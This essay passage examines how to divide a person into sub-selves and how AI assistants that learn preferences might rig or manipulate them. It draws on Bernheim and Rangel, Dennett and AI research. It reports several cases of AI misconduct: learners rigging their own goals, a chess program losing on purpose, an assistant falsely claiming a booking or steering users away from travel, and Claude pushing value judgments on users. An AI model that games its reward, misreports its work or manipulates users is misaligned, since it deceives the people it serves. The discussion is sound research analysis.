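Suppose that succeeding as a banker is worth 10 points and succeeding as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is easier, and that asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right. In the riggable case, the child still asks her, and scores 9 instead of 1. But if banking is the right goal, the child would have scored 10 instead of 9 by asking the father, and if medicine is right, 1 instead of 0. The child therefore accepts a lower score by both standards to be judged by the easier one.

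Helen's assistant is in a similar position if she tends to ask for sleep at noon and for company at eleven at night. If the assistant decides when to ask her, it can influence which answer it gets, and it could ask at night if company is easier to provide.

The assistant may also score better by its own calculation if it never asks. Armstrong and colleagues simulated a case in which both parents, if asked, would say "doctor". Before asking, the learner treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it skipped the question and chose banking for the money. It scored 4.9 by its own calculation but −0.1 by the correct standard.

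Even an unriggable process can go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss determines whether a chess program plays White or Black, and its goal is supposed to be a win for its own side. Before the toss, the program can swap the goals, so that its goal is a win for its opponent. A White win and a Black win are still equally likely to be its goal, so the process is unriggable, but the program will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

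### Which Bob should the system please?

In that work, the learner influences its own beliefs about the right goal. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that influence what the person actually wants. It splits a person by time, describing them as having different reward functions at different times.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob objects at first and values this at −100, but seeing them once turns him into a believer, who values each further showing at 100. If showing nothing is worth 0, the best policy over three rounds depends on whose judgment counts:

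| Whose judgment counts | Value of showing them three times | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is in each round | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | shows them |
| Bob as he ends up | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | shows them |
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | shows nothing |
| Every possible Bob, none of whom may lose | the original Bob loses 300 | shows nothing |

The table seems to favor the original Bob. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can look desirable if the same numbers describe a different story, such as a girl who hates her first piano lesson and then loves playing. The formal model alone may therefore not be enough to identify the right objective. They compared eight objectives, including these four, and found that each one either rewards undesirable influence in some cases or is so cautious that the system often does nothing.

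### What researchers have found in deployed assistants

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, from one week in December 2025, by whether they could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, but about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of these distortions. In some severe cases, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "manipulative" and told users to leave them, without helping users work out what they themselves valued.

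In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with at least moderate potential for distortion received more approval than average. A company that trained its assistant on such ratings could therefore reward the wrong behavior, although some people may like to be told what to do.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In about 1 in 5,500 conversations, users seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the assistant had drafted and then saying "it wasn't me". The researchers found no conversation in which a user had clearly adopted a value judgment that wasn't their own, but they could only detect this if the user said so before the conversation ended. Their evidence also tends to favor the self who speaks last. Someone who asks for an angry message and sends it wanted to send it at the time, and later regret alone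 doesn't establish which self was authentic.

Other studies have found that assistants can serve something other than the user's wants. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) finds that GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each kept recommending the same favorites, whatever the type of user or the wording of the request. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that language models can favor sponsored products, and tests a remedy on twelve models. These are signs of bias, which an assistant can have without any theory about its user's parts.

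An assistant that cites preferences selectively could often find support for one response in what a user says and for a different one in the user's ratings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu's *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what 1,396 people said they valued in AI responses with how they rated 29,347 responses. People who said a quality mattered to them gave higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it, but not to responses whose text scored higher on measures of it. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), people rated equivalent prompts differently when the wording changed, although this is weak evidence because the study had only 15 participants and two pairs of prompts.

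None of these studies found a deployed assistant inventing a part of its user to justify what it was about to do. The clearest examples of biased questions and self-serving reasons come from simulations that researchers designed to produce them, and Li's mild incentive had no effect. The concern is reasonable because each element exists, but nobody has shown that deployed assistants combine them.

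### Fixing the parts in advance

The simplest safeguard is to settle the decomposition before the assistant knows which action it must defend. Helen could specify at noon that her wish for sleep takes priority after eleven. After that, the assistant could not add parts or swap their labels.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the idea with an envelope. A system told to pursue the goal someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't influence that goal. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the system can write the goal itself. They also suggest telling the system to pursue the goal someone would have written if nobody had turned it on. The system could still tamper with the envelope, but it would learn nothing by doing so about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

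The drawback is that Helen can't easily correct the model later. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences at the start. If the patient initially approves of his unhealthy thoughts, the chatbot will keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

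A fixed goal doesn't prevent the system from changing the person, either. In another of the paper's examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that kept serving his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

Whoever decides how to divide a person into parts also has power over the result. A company could split Helen's wish for companionship into friendship, curiosity and play, and give each a full vote, so that one wish gets three votes.

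### Acting only where the accounts agree

The assistant could instead consider several reasonable decompositions and take an action only if they all support it. For example, it could save Helen's unfinished letter at eleven, since neither a part that wants sleep nor one that wants company would object. Kulveit expects that people's parts would easily agree on some things, such as not dying horribly.

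But they may agree on little else. When Carroll and colleagues required that no possible self lose out, doing nothing was often the only option left. Li tested a similar rule, which approved a recommendation only if it was nearly the best one for every shopper who could have given the same answer. After one-sided questions, the rule approved 16 of 40 recommendations. The sponsored product was the best choice in 16 of the 40 cases, and the rule approved only 4 of those. Having the assistant ask a neutral question whenever the rule withheld approval gave no better results than asking the neutral question first.

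Someone also has to decide which decompositions are reasonable, because if every possible part gets a veto, the assistant can never act. Doing nothing also favors some parts over others. If the assistant stops replying at eleven, the conversation ends, which is what the part that wants sleep would have chosen.

### Letting someone else choose

A regulator, a therapist or a second AI system could choose the decomposition, or at least check the assistant's choice. This would help most if the outsider gained nothing from longer conversations.

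Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it backfired in a simulation where the assistant's attempts to book travel kept failing. Without the filter, the assistant learned to claim it had made the booking. With the filter, it learned to talk users out of traveling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This is harder to recognize as manipulation because a helpful travel agent might ask the same thing.

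An outsider auditing Helen's assistant would also need to see what it asked her, not just whether its actions fit her answers. Li had an AI judge review 20 recommendations that followed one-sided questions. The judge found all 20 consistent with the shopper's answer, although five were clearly poor choices for them. When it also assessed whether the questions had covered the important trade-off, it flagged all 20.

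An independent outsider can still be wrong about Helen. In *Mental subagent implications for AI Safety*, moridinamael (2021) imagines an AI system that can see all of a person's parts and has to decide which to ignore. It might judge each part by how all the others would feel if that part got its way, and disregard the parts that do very badly. moridinamael worries that such a system could discard sex or the desire for status, because both involve impulses people are reluctant to endorse.

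### Letting Helen object

The assistant could tell Helen that it is asking another question because it thinks part of her wants company, and let her disagree. She would then have a chance to correct a mistake that no outsider would notice. Users can sometimes change an assistant's behavior with little effort. In *Just Ask for a Table*, a user instruction of about thirty tokens removed the bias toward sponsored products in all twelve models, except for harmful products.

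However, the people who most need to object may be the least likely to do so. Sharma and colleagues found that users rarely pushed back in conversations where they let the assistant make value judgments for them. People may also misjudge how best to explain themselves. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) found that an AI system could predict people's preferences as well from two of their choices as from their written instructions. When participants could pick the method, they often picked the less accurate one.

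Objecting is also useless if the assistant can explain the objection away. If Helen says that she does want to sleep, the assistant can attribute this to the part that repeats what people are supposed to say. Her objection protects her only if the assistant has to accept it no matter which part it came from. But an assistant that always obeys Helen's latest instruction must also obey her at eleven, when she says to forget the limit she set at noon.

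## The tests proposed for choosing one decomposition

Helen's assistant can always find a part of her that wants what it is about to do, so it would help to have a test that chooses between descriptions of a person. More observation of the person is the obvious one. It would be enough in some of the cases so far, but not in others:

| Person | What the rival accounts disagree about | Would more behavior decide? |
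|---|---|---|
| The sleeper | the number of parts, and whether they take turns or compete | partly: an early night rules out selves that change with the clock, but not selves that change with sleepiness |
| Plato's thirsty man | the number of parts, and which desires belong to each | no: the same desires lead to the same acts however we group them |
| The diner | what each part likes | no: we already know the order from every menu |
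| The dieter | the number of parts, and whether they coexist | partly: meals separate Ruth from Sam if both predict themselves correctly, but can barely separate Sam from some versions of Nina |
| The person with a free evening | the number of parts, and what each likes | partly: gambles separate some committees, but can't exclude an extra member |
| The gambler | what he wants, and what counts as a mistake | no, even if we know his whole policy |
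| The person with a job offer | the number of drives and their weights | yes for the weights, if the person has faced similar choices, but not for the number |
| Tom, who scrolls | the number of parts, and whether they coexist | partly: leaving during a forced pause counts against an evening self, unless selves can change during the pause |
| People choosing between sums of money | whether one part or two value the money | partly: delaying every payment counts against a part that wants money today, but not one that wants the earliest payment |
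| Helen | which part has authority | no |

Behavior is most useful for identifying the subagents' weights, because changing them changes what the person does, and least useful for identifying the wishes of a subagent that never gets its way. Borah and Garg (2021) ask how far a person's choices identify each self's preferences when a "should-self" first removes the options it considers worst and a "want-self" then picks its favorite from the rest. If the should-self removes cake from every menu that offers anything else, the person's choices can't show how much the want-self likes cake.

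### Few parts and short descriptions

One proposal is to prefer the decomposition with the fewest parts. This is appealing because, as Ambrus and Rozen found, a theory about the parts usually can't be proven wrong unless their number is limited.

But preferring the fewest parts doesn't distinguish between the five pairs that fit the diner, since each pair has two. It can also favor strange accounts, like the two rankings that explain why someone always orders the second-cheapest of four wines. Whenever a single self with changing preferences can reproduce the behavior, this criterion selects the single self, and so rules out multiple parts without examining the person.

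The length of the whole description may be a better measure than the number of parts. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full listing, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. His examples are pictures made of 900 black or white dots, which take 900 bits to list dot by dot. If the dots mostly alternate in runs of ten black and ten white, giving that rule and a list of exceptions takes fewer bits. In a picture of pure noise, there are so many exceptions that the rule saves nothing.

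Favoring shorter descriptions gives a good reason to reject an account that adds a new part to a person for every decision, because such an account is only a list of decisions. It doesn't help decide whether a gambler wants money or wants to lose it and is bad at losing, since the second description is only a few bits longer. Dennett's definition of a real pattern also allows several patterns in the same data, because each description only has to be shorter than the full list of data.

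### Predictions and mechanisms

Predicting new behavior is harder than fitting old behavior, so prediction is a stricter test. It counts against dividing the sleeper into selves that change with the clock, because that division wrongly predicts that the sleeper will stay in bed even after an early night. Prediction is also a better test than counting parts for the wine drinker. If the restaurant adds a fifth wine, two rankings are no longer enough, but the assumption that the drinker wants to save money but avoids the cheapest bottle immediately predicts the next order. Prediction can't separate decompositions that imply the same behavior in every situation, such as the sleeper as a planner and an appetite and the sleeper as a single self.

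Accuracy can also conflict with simplicity. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a picture. Jones uses a simple rule and accepts many errors. Brown has found a further pattern in those errors and is wrong only 5 percent of the time. Suppose a correct bet wins $1, a wrong bet loses $1, and Jones is right 70 percent of the time. Jones then averages 40 cents per bet and Brown averages 90 cents. But if Jones can place three bets in the time Brown takes to place one, Jones makes $1.20 for every 90 cents Brown makes. Researchers faced a similar choice with the mice in the maze, and they reported three goals even though six predicted the movements best.

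Another approach is to look for mechanisms that can fail separately, as wanting something and waiting for it seem to after damage to the prefrontal cortex. But finding a mechanism doesn't establish that it has desires, as the example of the sleeper's three modules showed.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) suggest using evidence about the brain more modestly, to check whether people understood their options. Suppose someone picks one option after hearing both described, but picks the other when part of the description is in writing. If a scan shows damage to the person's visual system, we should trust the choice that relied only on hearing.

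Bernheim and Rangel make a similar argument about addiction. They cite evidence that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward when the user encounters drug-related cues, and conclude that choices around those cues are a poor guide to the user's welfare. The argument applies equally whether the user has one part or several.

### Wishes that last

We might prefer parts whose preferences are stable, because a wish that lasts overnight and survives a good argument is less likely to be a passing mood. This criterion works well for the people who set limits on their phone use, most of whom still had those limits weeks later, but badly for someone with an eating disorder, whose calm resolution to eat almost nothing may last for years.

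For the sleeper, the account with the fewest parts is not the one with the most stable preferences. The single self has the fewest parts, but its preference switches overnight from getting up to sleeping. Dividing the sleeper into a planner that always wants to get up and an appetite that always wants to sleep adds a part but keeps each part's preference stable. If a friend drags the sleeper out of bed at six, the friend is helping the planner on the two-part account, but on the single-self account no one wants to get up by then.

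We could also follow what a person usually chooses and ignore the exceptions. Bernheim and Rangel object that there is more than one way to count choices. Suppose a dieter would turn down cake for Friday's dinner if asked on any earlier day, but would accept it at the table. If we count the days on which we could ask, the dieter refuses on most of them. But if the dieter normally decides about cake only when a waiter offers it, most actual decisions are to accept. The person may also decide best in a rare situation, for example because it is the only time someone explains the options clearly.

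Keeping only the choices that are consistent with one another does not help either. The sleeper's evening choices are consistent, and so are the morning ones. Bernheim and Rangel point out that any choice is coherent when considered alone.

### Which part does the endorsing?

The person could also decide which parts to recognize. This respects people's authority over their own lives, and it seems to work for Leontius, who condemned his wish to look at the corpses even as he gave in to it. But on Plato's account, the condemnation came from spirit, so one part was judging another.

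Helen endorses her wish for sleep at noon and her wish for company at eleven. We could ask her which endorsement should count, but her answer may also depend on when we ask.

Bernheim and Rangel show why asking the person which choice to respect doesn't settle the matter. Suppose we ask the dieter whether to respect the refusal of cake at breakfast or the order for it at dinner. The dieter has to answer by breakfast, while both choices are still open, so the answer is itself a decision made at a distance from the cake. It can't establish that such decisions deserve more trust. Asking who should settle that question raises another of the same kind, and so on without end, and the answers might contradict one another from one level to the next.

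One way to stop the regress is to deny that parts can endorse anything. *Normative Economics and Paternalism* argues that selves may have preferences but only persons have values. If so, Helen's commitment to getting enough sleep would belong to her and not to a part of her. We would still need to know which of her conflicting statements expressed her values.

In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI systems that learn human values, accepts the circularity. Steiner thinks people can want a system to reason about them in a particular way without a deep justification. This is reasonable for someone with settled views about how others should see them, but Helen's views change between noon and eleven, so her assistant can't use them to decide what to do.

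What people say also depends on how they understand the question. Bernheim (2016) gives the example of Norma, who says at a party that she would be happier with wine but chooses soda because she has to drive home. An assistant that took her statement as an endorsement of wine would give her wine when she would choose soda.

### Useful for whom?

Perhaps a decomposition only has to suit its purpose. Someone who just wants to predict when the sleeper will get up can use whichever tied account is easiest to calculate, and a therapist can describe a patient as having protective parts if this helps the patient recover.

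This criterion is less helpful when people have conflicting purposes. The company that runs Helen's assistant may find it useful to describe her as lonely, because lonely people have long conversations. If we insist that the purpose be to give Helen what she wants, we need to know what she wants before we can tell which description is useful.

### Joints in the mind or patterns in behavior

Realists about parts believe that some decomposition matches real divisions in the mind, even if nobody has found it yet. They can point out that science has often discovered hidden structure behind behavior that several theories could explain, and that brain damage already shows some processes are separate. If they are right, the criteria conflict because they are imperfect evidence about those divisions.

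Dennett attributes a similar view about beliefs to the philosopher Jerry Fodor and calls it "industrial-strength Realism". On this view, beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behavior also exists as structures in the brain. Dennett compares this to a program that prints perfect black bars and then adds noise. The picture is messy, but anyone who read the program would find the bars. A realist about parts might similarly expect to find a planner in the sleeper's brain, even though other influences obscure it in behavior.

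Dennett replies that bars can appear even if no step in the program draws them. He scattered dots around five centers, then repeatedly picked three neighboring dots at random and gave all three the color of the majority. Edges gradually formed until the picture resembled the bars. In the same way, many small processes in the brain could together produce behavior that looks like the work of a planner.

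A realist can answer that the two programs place the edges slightly differently, so there is still a fact about which one produced the picture. Dennett agrees, but says it can be rational to ignore the difference and describe both pictures as bars. That is good advice for predicting dots, but a friend who wants to help the sleeper's planner has a reason to care whether the planner exists.

Bernheim doubts that there is anything for realists to find. He describes "true preferences" as fictions and compares theories of multiple selves to a mild form of multiple personality disorder. He thinks people combine their feelings into an overall judgment only when they have to choose or answer a question, and that the weight of each feeling can depend on the situation. Someone may be worried about a family conflict, pleased by a good wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, without any overall sense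 of how well they are doing. On this view, the sleeper has reasons to get up and reasons to stay in bed, but no planner or settled preference.

Pluralists think that several decompositions can be equally good and that our purposes decide between them. In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently. Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, this wouldn't prove Brown's interpretation correct, because Jones always expected some errors, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether Ella would order steak or lobster. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which interpretation is correct if each interpreter is sometimes right when the other is wrong and neither can find a pattern in these cases.

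Some interpretations are still unacceptable. We should reject a prediction if the only way to defend it is to say that Ella mistook bullets for chocolates in foil. Dennett also contrasts everyday psychology with astrology, noting that nobody has ever become rich by betting on astrological patterns.

The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which describe the same temperature with different numbers. Dennett finds this comparison too reassuring, because rival interpretations can predict different acts. The comparison also fails for the two accounts of the sleeper, one with a planner and one with a single self, even though they predict the same acts. We can convert 32 degrees Fahrenheit to 0 degrees Celsius, but we can't convert "part of the sleeper still wants to get up" into a truth about the single self, which wants to stay in bed.

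Steiner is also a pluralist, and argues that there is no true set of values behind our models of a person, so we can compare the values we infer from one model only with those we infer from others. Steiner's list of failures includes an AI system that resolves disagreements between models in a way people dislike, or that pushes the world into a state where it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences. Steiner also doubts that the strange situations where all the models disagree contain some wonderful future. This is a good reason for an AI system to avoid those situations, but it doesn't help with everyday cases like the sleeper, where the models disagree every morning at six.

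### Using only what never conflicts

We could also try to avoid choosing a decomposition by keeping only what all the possible decompositions share. Green and Hojman (2007), in *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, explain choices as compromises among conflicting preferences a person holds at once. More than one set of preferences may fit the same choices, so they characterize all the sets that fit and use them to bound how much a change helps or harms the person.

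But all the possible parts may agree on very little. In Pair 1, both of the diner's parts like frog's legs least. In Pair 2, one part prefers frog's legs to steak and the other prefers them to chicken. If we require every part in every pair to agree, we can't rank any two dishes.

Bernheim and Rangel instead look for agreement among the diner's choices. They say that a person *unambiguously chooses* one option over another if the person never picks the other when the first is available. The diner's four orders give these results:

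| Dishes compared | Orders from menus that offer both | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken and frog's legs | chicken from the two, steak from all three | chicken above frog's legs |
| Steak and frog's legs | steak from the two, steak from all three | steak above frog's legs |
| Chicken and steak | chicken from the two, steak from all three | none |

This is why the waiter who ran out of steak could bring chicken without any theory about the diner's parts.

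This ranking can't contain a cycle as long as people choose something from every menu. If it put A above B, B above C, and C above A, someone offered all three could not choose any of them, because each ranks below another.

The ranking also never places a dish above one that the diner ordered from the same menu. It therefore can't rank steak and chicken against each other, because the diner ordered steak from the long menu and chicken from the short one. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other ranking with this property leaves more pairs of dishes unranked.

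The method is compatible with multiple selves but doesn't require them. Suppose a person has several fixed preferences, and an irrelevant number, such as one on a sign outside the restaurant, determines which of them guides the person's choices. Suppose also that any menu can appear with any number. The person then unambiguously chooses one option over another exactly when all the preferences favor it, which is the same result as requiring agreement among "selves" with those preferences.

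The economist Robert Sugden criticizes most attempts to judge the welfare of people who choose inconsistently for assuming that these people have latent preferences and a rational agent inside them. Thoma (2021) defends Bernheim and Rangel's approach against this criticism, but thinks economists must first rethink the normative foundations of measuring welfare.

Bernheim and Rangel make their own normative assumption that a person's choices deserve respect because they are choices, not because they reveal the person's aims. If the gambler really wanted to lose money but was bad at it, respecting his choices would not give him what he wanted.

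### When a decision is due

A host who has to order for the diner in advance can use Bernheim and Rangel's ranking only to rule out frog's legs. Sometimes a partial answer like this is enough. Bernheim considers someone who will accept amounts between $3 and $5 for an object, depending on how the choice is presented. He concludes that the object is worth between $3 and $5 to them. Buying it for $2 would therefore make them better off and buying it for $6 would make them worse off, but we can't tell which is true at $4.

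The method is least decisive when a person's choices conflict most. Bernheim and Rangel prove that if a person is only slightly inconsistent, their method gives nearly the same answers as ordinary welfare economics, but they acknowledge that it may rank very few options if the conflicts are severe. At ten in the evening, the sleeper chooses to get up at six, but at six chooses to stay in bed, so the method ranks neither option above the other. The friend beside the bed must still either drag the sleeper out, which enforces the evening's choice, or leave the room, which lets the morning's choice stand.

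Missing rankings are also a problem when a decision affects many people. Economists call an arrangement Pareto optimal if no alternative would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. Mandler (2016), in *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics*, points out that gaps in people's preferences can make many or even all arrangements Pareto optimal. If one person can't compare two arrangements, we can't say that switching between them would leave nobody worse off.

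Mandler argues that adding up people's benefits, as utilitarians do, can still identify a single best arrangement. Suppose two people with the same tastes can't say how much bread is worth compared with holidays, but each values every extra loaf less than the last. Dividing ten loaves equally gives the greatest total benefit whatever bread is worth, provided it is worth the same to both. This is harder with the parts of one person, because someone with a job offer may have no idea how to compare the benefit to their ambition with the benefit to their attachment.

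We can fill some gaps in the ranking by ignoring mistaken choices. If the diner ordered steak from the long menu only because they thought the chicken had sold out, we can ignore that order and rank chicken above steak. Bernheim and Rangel would look for evidence that the diner had misunderstood the menu, so that nobody can dismiss an order just because they disagree with it.

Manzini and Mariotti, in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, argue that policymakers should rely on a model of how people choose. In one model of the diner, frog's legs matter only as a sign of a good kitchen. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that a feature belongs to an option if it stays the same when someone else makes the choice. A car's color stays the same, unlike the time at which its buyer decides. The quality of a kitchen also stays the same if a host orders, so under this model we can return to the single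 ranking that puts chicken between good steak and doubtful steak. The host then knows what to order, but has to accept one explanation of why the diner switches, even though five pairs of parts fit the same orders.
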